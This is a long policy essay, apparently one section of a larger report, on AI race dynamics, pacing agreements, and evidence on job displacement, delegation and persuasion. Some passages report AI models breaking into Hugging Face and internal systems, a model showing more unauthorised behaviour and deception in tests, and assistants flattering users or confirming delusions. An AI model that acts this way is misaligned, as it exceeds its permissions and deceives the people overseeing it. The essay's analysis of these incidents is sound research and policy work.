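Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals can be understood as an attempt to reach the better outcome without a penalty. It helps only if rivals respond in the same way. Suppose B copies A's choice with probability *m* and otherwise does the opposite. A's average scores are then:

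- from restraint, 3*m* + 1(1 − *m*) = 1 + 2*m*
- from racing, 2*m* + 4(1 − *m*) = 4 − 2*m*

Restraint is better only if *m* is above 0.75, so B would have to copy A more than three times out of four. To do that, B would need fairly reliable information about what A was doing, which outside inspectors could provide. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. If every developer admitted such assessors, each would have better evidence of what its rivals were doing than the rivals' own claims.

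### What the game leaves out

Real developers make this choice repeatedly. Each could restrain itself as long as the other did, and race permanently if the other ever raced. With these scores, that threat is enough to sustain restraint if there is always at least an even chance of another round. But a developer that expects AI to automate research soon may think that the winner of this round will be too far ahead to catch in the next, in which case the threat would do little to deter it from racing.

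Developers can also talk to each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called on 12 September 2026 for companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the call was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season ploy.

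Antitrust law may prevent an agreement. Within a week, four subscribers had sued the companies, arguing that a joint slowdown was illegal and would reduce the value of what customers pay for. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the subscribers did not object to any company slowing down by itself. If they are right, the law allows a developer to slow down alone, which earns it 1 when its rival races, but forbids the agreement that would earn both developers 3.

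However, there are good reasons to be wary of letting rivals agree to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to the industry policing itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. When one company is ahead, a joint slowdown could preserve its advantage.

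The game also has no players outside the agreement. Amodei thinks that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over developers in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argued in August that American restraint would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If that is correct, the leaders are partly creating the rivals they fear by racing, and they would lose less by slowing down than the scores imply.

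Agreement has been difficult even among the American companies. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get every developer to accept one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that pacing will take both collective action among developers and government measures that "shift incentives", as the penalty does in the game.

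### Was it a mistake to drop the promise to pause?

Williams and Freund were rather negative about Anthropic's rewrite at first. They worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and might have pushed others to deal with the collective action problem. They think a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway would not have the same effect.

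Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Williams and Freund understood why the company lost trust over this, since it had not corrected the impression. They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

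They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't follow, and that the effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the new policy and how other companies responded.

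That is a reasonable conclusion if the promise was empty. But a promise that a company will probably break can still be useful if breaking it is embarrassing, and Anthropic gave up that pressure before it had faced the situation it feared. Williams and Freund also argued that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Amodei has since moved in that direction. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them.

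### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's conduct that summer is the best evidence that competition still leaves developers a choice. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited service fairly quickly and then checked each job separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

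OpenAI reported that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. But smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, the company let some work continue under stricter security and paused the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns, and contrasted the slowdown with Anthropic's decision in February.

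In late September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that the model had also shown more deception in tests.

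In the game, a developer would never do this without a penalty or a reliable promise from its rivals. OpenAI may have faced different payoffs, since a model that attacks other companies is a commercial and legal liability as well as a danger. It had also written a rule in advance and would have had to break it publicly. Competition still influenced its thinking. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters there was great urgency to prepare for similar developments outside the company.

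### Would developers show the same restraint over slow harms?

The pauses show that a developer can accept some competitive disadvantage on its own. They are much weaker evidence that one would do so for slow harms, which would lack most of what prompted the pauses. The break-in happened on a specific date and had an identifiable victim, and OpenAI's models had also compromised some of its own research systems. OpenAI's framework included a threshold for cyber capabilities, but the company has none for people's growing dependence on AI. Engineers could make enough repairs in a few weeks for some of the work to resume, but no comparable repair would let OpenAI declare the problem of dependence solved.

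OpenAI also restricted training and unreleased models, while customers could keep using the models it already sold. To slow displacement, a developer would have to limit lawful sales, which would reduce revenue more directly than delaying research.

Developers might not want mutual restraint in this case. In the game, both prefer it to a race, which makes sense if racing could end in a catastrophe that hurts them too. But workers would bear most of the harm from displacement, while the developers would collect the revenue. Suppose a race therefore gives each developer 3.5 instead of 2, with the other scores unchanged. Both would then prefer a race to mutual restraint, so they would have no reason to sign an agreement even if they trusted each other completely. The penalty of 2 would also be too small, because a developer whose rival raced would get 1.5 by racing and only 1 by holding back.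 The penalty would have to exceed 2.5 to make restraint better in every case.

Slower progress at the frontier could still reduce slow harms indirectly. Amodei includes "serious economic disruption" among the risks that a commercial race makes worse, and slower progress would give workers and legislators more time to adapt. But firms can delegate more to the models they already have, as in the ten-year example, where the share of decisions made by humans fell to 30% although the technology did not improve. A developer would give better evidence of restraint over slow harms if it turned down a lawful, profitable contract that its competitors could still take, because of the combined effect of many such contracts.

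## What evidence is there of displacement, delegation and lost influence?

So far nobody has shown that AI is reducing people's influence over the economy or the state. Researchers have measured changes that might lead to such a loss: how many jobs AI has replaced, how much work people hand over to it, and how it affects what individual users believe and do. The best evidence, which is on jobs, suggests that firms are hiring fewer young people in some occupations but that overall employment has not fallen.

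### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, and sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

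The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at the firms it covered rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%.

Between 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study therefore puts the shortfall at 19%, compared with what employment in the exposed groups would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. An earlier version of the study gave 13% for that month, but it used a different method. Older workers had no comparable gap.

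The firms were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs were not leaving or being dismissed any faster than others. The decline appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not in those where they mostly use it as an aid. Both findings are what one would expect if AI were replacing entry-level work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown the cause.

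One reason for caution is that exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates. Adjusting for this shrank the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Alternatively, AI may hurt them because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

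The pandemic also complicates the trend. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, but roughly 13 of those only reversed the earlier rise, which leaves about 17 to explain.

The most serious doubt about the payroll data comes from the American Community Survey, a large national survey. For 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of only 2.2 points for young workers, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The firms in the payroll sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the national effect may be much smaller than 19%. But the survey comparison stops in 2024, and the gap in the payroll data has widened since then.

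Studies of the whole labour market tend to find little effect from AI. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited, as the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had also found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI.

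These results are compatible with a large effect on young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them had exposed jobs in 2022. Their shortfall therefore comes to about 1% of all jobs in the sample, which would be easy to miss in a national total.

A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), gives a larger figure. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. This report, too, attributes the gap to slower hiring rather than dismissals. Its researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it, and nobody can check whether the earlier growth would have continued without AI.

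If AI mostly reduces hiring, displacement will be harder to see because firms will have no redundancies to announce, and harder to resist because people who were never hired can't go on strike.

### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for displacement because chatbots can already answer many routine questions. The workforce data company Revelio Labs estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the world's call centres employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Headcount fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall.

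The decline in call-centre jobs started in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, these jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out. Since then they have stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing. That makes a general economic slump a less likely explanation, but call centres could also have lost work for reasons specific to the industry, such as customers using websites instead of phoning.

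Most people who leave call centres in these countries do not move to better jobs. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Contact-centre and business-process firms in the Philippines added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. This growth is compatible with a global decline if companies are moving work there from more expensive countries. The Philippine figure also includes business services other than answering calls, and it covers 2025, whereas Revelio Labs recorded the steepest fall in its latest quarter. Punongbayan adds that hiring might have been stronger without AI, which can't be determined from the industry's total.

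He also mentions a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour, with the least experienced benefiting most. If the number of issues stayed the same, a call centre could manage with about 13% fewer people. If lower prices attracted 15% more work, it would need as many people as before. So a tool that makes beginners better at their jobs can still lead firms to hire fewer of them if demand doesn't grow enough.

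### What people delegate

Employees can keep their jobs and still make fewer decisions. In April 2026, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, the study found that where these companies used AI, workers supervised automated systems more and operated processes by hand less. It found no consistent change in the skills they needed.

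This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that a growing share of human work would consist of controlling AI. It is only weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect competition to reduce the number of supervisors later. To tell which is right, researchers would have to return to the same companies after the technology has improved and check how many supervisors remain and how often they overrule the AI. A study of about 20 companies also can't show how common the change is across an economy.

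Anthropic has more direct data on supervision, although much of it concerns programmers. Its February 2026 study of agents also examined nearly a million actions taken through its developer interface. People appeared to have some involvement in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones, which are probably harder to check. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and that experienced users, who give agents more independence, may also attempt more of the complex work.

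Less supervision can be a reasonable response to better performance. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

These figures are limited because they cover one company's customers and rely on Claude's own classification of whether a person was involved. Anthropic also cannot see what its customers do afterwards, so an action that looks unsupervised may get a thorough review later.

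A person may also be involved without exercising much judgement. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission requests, and it replaced those requests with an automated check as the default on most plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not necessarily show carelessness, but Anthropic thought many people were clicking by reflex. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the wider problem automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to have given up control of the small steps but kept a good deal of control over what the agent was trying to do.

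The use of such agents is spreading quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. But this is weak evidence about the decisions that matter most to the disempowerment argument, such as whom a company dismisses or which benefit claims a ministry rejects. Mistakes in those decisions can be harder to correct than an agent's edit to a file, which an engineer can usually undo. Someone whose claim a machine has wrongly rejected may not know whom to ask.

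### AI's influence on individual users

*Who's in Charge?* comes closest to measuring disempowerment directly. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study concerns "situational disempowerment", which people experience to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values.

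The researchers studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so they mainly looked for the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, they counted the potential as severe if an AI confirmed a delusion or a user systematically left moral judgements to the AI. A small model filtered out conversations with no apparent relevance, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe", so that people did not have to read private chats.

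Anthropic describes severe cases as those in which AI shapes someone's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that it fundamentally compromises their judgement. Severe potential for a distorted view of reality was the most common kind, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

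The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never tell it so.

The rates for "severe" are less certain than their decimal places suggest. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with people's, over 95% were within one level of each other on a four-level scale. This test counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing, but the headline rates depend on telling them apart.

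Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on society and culture, but in under 1% of those on software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, the rate seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the mix of users who chose to give feedback may have changed.

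Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average. This gives some support to the earlier scenario in which people prefer flattering assistants and truthful ones sell poorly. A developer that trained its models to win users' approval could unintentionally make the problem worse.

None of this measures influence over institutions. If an insurer replaced a claims handler with Claude, that person would not appear in the data. The study also does not generally count losing a skill as disempowerment, and compares it to forgetting how to navigate by the stars when satellite navigation is available. That is sensible for an individual, but less so for a ministry that may one day need to take the work back. The study describes the disempowerment in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the kind it examined.

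### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

AI could also affect politics by changing what voters think, and in controlled experiments it is very good at this. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 20,000 text conversations. The models moved people's views about 5 points more than the human experts did, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026).

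Participants in such experiments agree to a conversation in which the AI tries to change their minds, which few people would seek out at home. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

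Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

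The experiment is good evidence that a company could not easily and secretly turn its users' politics around. It is weaker evidence against small, lasting effects. If each eight-week period added another point, opinion would move by 6 or 7 points in a year, enough to decide many elections, but the experiment does not show that the effect adds up or even lasts. Rival chatbots might also push opinion in opposite directions.

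The experiment provides even less evidence about the slow cultural change that *Memetic Capture* describes, which can happen without anyone persuading anyone else. All three groups used a chatbot, so comparing them could not reveal an effect of chatbot use itself. To detect such an effect, researchers would need a group that used no chatbot, and probably several years.

### From fewer jobs to less influence

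Even if AI has caused the whole shortfall among young workers, and programmers really are giving up decisions to agents, it would not follow that companies or governments give people less attention. Nobody appears to have measured whether they do. EconoTimes notes that Kulveit and colleagues offer a scenario rather than evidence of a loss across society.

Part of the step from displacement to lost influence is fairly well understood. In an essay quoted by Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, argues that tight job markets give workers more offers and let them demand better pay and conditions. If AI reduces demand for workers, they should lose some of that leverage over their employers.

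Pay might show whether workers exposed to AI have started to lose bargaining power. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small and not limited to young workers. Among young new recruits, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. This suggests that exposed workers haven't yet lost a lot of bargaining power, but the evidence is weak because employers are often slow to change salaries and the data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares.

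Leverage over an employer is also different from influence over a government. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job and little bargaining power, but they could still vote, march and join movements. Two years later Congress passed the Social Security Act, which set up unemployment insurance and old-age pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that employers and the army expected to need these people again, which might not be true after AI had replaced them. The example does not refute their argument, but it shows that a government can do more for people when demand for their labor is low.

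Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, how much cultural content it produces, and its use in making policy and law. These measures would be useful, but they mostly track how much AI does rather than how much power people have, so a high figure for any of them would not by itself show that people had lost influence. Researchers would also need to record outcomes, such as whether a government changes course when most of its citizens want it to, or how often people who challenge an automated decision succeed.

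### Governments that live on oil

Oil-rich states are the closest existing test of whether governments neglect people whose work they don't need. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after accounting for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets a government tax people lightly and buy their support, which gives them less reason to demand a say, and that it also pays for stronger security forces.

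In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that dependence on oil and minerals makes countries more authoritarian. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing dependence did not generally have this effect. In 2014, Michael Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments in many oil-producing countries took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies.

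If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money. A government that owned the AI systems in its economy would be in much the same position as one that owns its oil. The oil research applies much less to a government that has to tax private owners of AI.

The evidence from oil states also doesn't closely match the prediction about democracies. Many oil-rich autocracies were not democratic before they found oil, so they show how rulers can keep power rather than how citizens lose power they already have. Norway was already a democracy and has remained one. Every oil state also still needs people as soldiers, police and officials, so even the most extreme is a milder case than the one Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

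The Gulf monarchies show that losing influence is separate from becoming poor. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give most of their citizens a high standard of living but very little say in how they are governed. Foreign workers do most of the work and have even fewer rights. Statistics on income and employment would not show how little power the citizens have.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

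EconoTimes notes that Kulveit and colleagues give neither a probability nor a timetable. Low unemployment in 2026 therefore can't refute their argument, because they could still say the loss will come later. Nor would high unemployment confirm it, since unemployment can rise for other reasons, as it did in the 1930s. But their argument implies that institutions will respond less to people as they come to need them less, and researchers could start testing that on a small scale.

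Researchers could compare firms that have automated most of a department with similar firms that have not. If the remaining staff in both won similar pay rises and were as successful in opposing changes to their work, the first step of the argument would look doubtful. Researchers could also compare towns or regions, checking whether public services deteriorate in places where AI has replaced the most workers but local tax revenue has held up.

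If models kept improving and companies still employed as many people to direct and overrule them, that would suggest Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the future of work. The evidence against the gradual disempowerment hypothesis would be stronger if organisations regularly took decisions back from AI after mistakes and still had staff who knew how to make those decisions.

The test would take longer for governments. Some states will probably come to depend more on taxes from capital and less on those from wages. If those states continued for a decade or two to pass laws that most citizens wanted and the owners of AI opposed, it would be hard to argue that people's influence depends mainly on their work.

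## Are these risks the responsibility of governments or of developers?

Most large developers think, with good reason, that governments should decide what to do if people begin to lose influence because of AI. But governments would need things that only developers have, such as detailed records of what customers delegate to AI, and a government may itself be one of those customers.

### Why Google DeepMind left structural risks out

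Google DeepMind's researchers have explained their reasons more fully than most. Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that structural risks are "much harder for an AI developer to address" than misuse or misalignment, because these risks often call for new norms or institutions and each may need its own remedy.

Later in the paper they add a reason based on timing. They describe structural risk as unintended harm whose causes extend over so long a period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it". By contrast, they think developers have to prepare for the severe harms the paper focuses on before anyone has seen them happen. They also expect disagreement about what would count as a solution to a structural risk, which a wider political discussion may have to settle.

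Another reason concerns testing. The researchers argue that examining a model can be enough to tell whether it is misaligned, because the fault lies in the model. But judging a structural risk requires looking at where and how people use the model, which a developer often can't see.

In their examples, AI companions could distract people from real relationships, surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent, and everyone could end up consulting the same assistant on moral questions. The researchers also list AI systems taking over more and more political and economic responsibilities, citing Kulveit and colleagues. They call these problems serious but doubt that all of them would amount to severe harm. They leave them to future work, which is understandable given how much this would be for one company's safety team to take on.

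They do think their technical work would help governments. If developers learn to train models towards any target, regulators can set loosely worded targets. For example, a legislature might require assistants to encourage users to think through moral questions for themselves. Such a law would be useless if no developer knew how to train a model to do that reliably.

### The case for governments

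Governments can tax and redistribute, and no company can do either on the necessary scale. Suppose again that ten million people lose jobs that paid $50,000 a year, and that their employers pay AI developers a tenth of the old wages for the replacement. The developers would receive $50 billion a year. If they gave all of it to the displaced workers, they would replace only a tenth of the lost pay. The other $450 billion would go to employers as profit and to customers as lower prices, and only a government could tax it. The one-tenth figure is hypothetical, but the same problem arises whenever AI is much cheaper than the people it replaces.

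In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei agrees that "a macroeconomic problem this large will require government intervention". He considers progressive taxation the natural response, whether general or aimed at AI companies. Governments can also impose rules on every developer and employer in a country at once.

Companies also have no mandate to decide how much work or authority people should keep. If a developer refused to sell software that handles insurance claims, claims handlers might keep their jobs and policyholders might pay more. Reasonable people disagree about that trade-off, whereas almost everyone wants to prevent epidemics. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) makes a similar point, naming governments, workers and the public among those who should shape AI's future, "not any one company or organization". The problem is worse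 when the decision concerns public authority. Citizens and their representatives should decide whether a ministry may let AI rule on benefit claims, and a company that settled the question in its terms of service would be taking some of their influence for itself.

One company's restraint may achieve little. In the ten-year example, when one of five developers withdrew, its customers moved to the others, and people kept hardly any more of the decisions than if it had stayed. Amodei argues that the market will eventually produce AI that cuts jobs, and that any competitive AI company will have to serve some of that demand.

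Finally, a framework that covers everything could become less effective. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". A threshold is useful if models rarely cross it and the company acts when one does. If nearly every model built for office work crossed a threshold for job displacement and the company released them anyway, its staff would learn that crossing a threshold need not change much. They might then respond too weakly when a model crossed a threshold because it could help someone start an epidemic.

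The argument that only governments can tax and bind everyone is very strong. The argument for keeping safety frameworks focused shows only that displacement belongs in a separate document, and OpenAI already has more than one.

The argument that companies lack a mandate to shape society also applies to what they already do. Selling AI that replaces people affects how much work is left for them, as would refusing to sell it. A defender could answer that a company needs a mandate to withhold a product in order to shape society, but not to sell lawful customers what they want. That is a fair answer for most products, but it doesn't cover choices that customers never asked for, such as default settings.

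### What developers know

Amodei says governments lack detailed, frequent data on how firms and industries are adopting AI. Anthropic has some of that data. Its Economic Index shows, almost in real time, how people use its models by industry, task and location, and separates work the AI does alone from work it does with a person.

By analogy with banking, developers have a duty to disclose their usage data but no duty to halt releases, even if they see displacement coming before anyone else. Banks know more than anyone about household borrowing, but nobody expects a single bank to set a national limit on debt. Governments require banks to report what they lend, and public authorities decide whether the total is becoming dangerous.

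We expect a drug company that discovers a lethal side effect to withdraw the drug as well as report it. Withdrawal protects the patients who would have taken the drug, but withdrawing an AI product does not help a claims handler if the insurer buys a similar one from another developer. If no rival could supply one, withdrawal would protect the claims handler too, and the developer's knowledge could oblige it to do more than publish.

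A duty to disclose would require companies to do more than they do now. When publication is voluntary, a company chooses what to measure and can stop publishing if the results become embarrassing. Usage data also doesn't show what happened to customers' staff. A government could combine figures from every developer with payroll and tax records to check whether employment falls where automated use rises. A developer couldn't do this alone because it lacks its rivals' figures and the government's records.

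### What developers design and sell

Developers also earn more when their customers delegate more to AI, which makes them poor judges of how much delegation is too much and is a reason to give that judgement to someone else. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) describes a market failure in which AI companies invest too little in safety because they are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems do. He proposes regulation as the remedy.

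It may also be a reason to make developers pay. OpenAI accepts this principle for electricity, committing in its public policy agenda of June 2026 to cover its own energy costs so that its data centres don't raise other people's bills. It makes no such commitment about wages. The two cases differ because when a worker loses income to a cheaper machine, somebody else usually gains from the lower cost. Developers' contributions are therefore easier to justify as sharing the gains from AI than as compensation for damage.

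The strongest reason to hold developers responsible is that they design the products. When Anthropic replaced permission requests with an automated check as the default in Claude Code, it changed how much many people delegated, without most of them having to choose. The change may well have been sensible, since users had been approving nearly every request. But no legislature could review every decision of this kind, so the company has to be responsible for them. It could be expected to keep important actions easy to check and undo, and to publish what happened after it changes a default.

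Amodei thinks developers can influence their customers too. He distinguishes firms that use AI for "cost savings", doing the same work with fewer people, from those that use it for "innovation", doing more with the same number. He hopes to steer some firms towards innovation and says Anthropic is thinking about how to do this.

How far a company can use productivity gains to do more work, rather than cut staff, depends on its business. If an insurer's claims handlers became twice as productive, it could have them investigate doubtful claims more thoroughly or spend longer with distressed customers, but a competitor that dismissed half its handlers could charge less. Amodei himself says only that steering companies away from staff cuts may buy some time.

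### Whether the law would arrive in time

Shah and colleagues say there is plenty of time, at least in principle, but they also consider it plausible that AI will automate research and speed up its own progress, leaving "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". If that happened, adoption might speed up as well.

In the earlier example, firms delegated 3% of their remaining human decisions each quarter. The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months to go from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. Over 13 quarters, or 39 months, the number of original decisions still made by people in the example would fall from 100 to 67. If firms delegated 12% each quarter instead, people would be making 19 by the time such a law took effect, and firms might no longer employ anyone who could take the decisions back.

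If Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay is right that AI's transformative effects will take decades, ordinary lawmaking should be fast enough. Amodei expects faster change. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he thinks slow adoption will "merely buy us time".

Even in the fast version, a company cannot replace the law, because its customers can still go elsewhere. The fast version does justify interim measures, such as contract conditions that a company drops once legislation is in place, and it gives governments a good reason to legislate in advance. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), OpenAI has proposed social programmes that can respond quickly. If benefits rose automatically once unemployment passed a set level,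 for example, parliament would not have to debate them during a crisis.

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that governments have been slow. Their May 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The Berkman Klein Center quotes their conclusion that "getting our policy act together is hard, but important", for future technologies as well as AI.

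### When the state is part of the problem

Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to become less responsive to citizens as it comes to need them less. If so, relying on governments to manage these risks means relying on one weakened system to repair the others.

Amodei shares part of this worry. He thinks democracy depends on the economy needing the whole population, and that if people lose this leverage, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". He is also uneasy that so much American economic growth comes from AI data centres, because this ties the government's political interests to the financial interests of large technology companies.

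This argument does not make developers a better choice. A developer answers to its owners and sells the technology that would weaken everyone else's position, whereas citizens can still vote a government out. The argument is stronger as a reason for governments to act early, while people's votes and work still count for a lot, and to keep those who write the rules independent of the industry's money.

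Developers have a stronger responsibility when the government is the customer. If a ministry wants AI to replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order, leaving the decision to the government means letting the buyer decide whether that use is acceptable. Courts and legislators might object, but unlike the developer, they may not know about the contract.

Amodei calls a government's use of AI for mass surveillance of its own people or for mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate", even in a democracy. He also fears that a handful of people could one day operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. A developer that refused a contract for such uses might lose it to a rival. But few companies can supply the most capable models, and a public refusal would at least warn legislators and voters.

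### What companies do outside their frameworks

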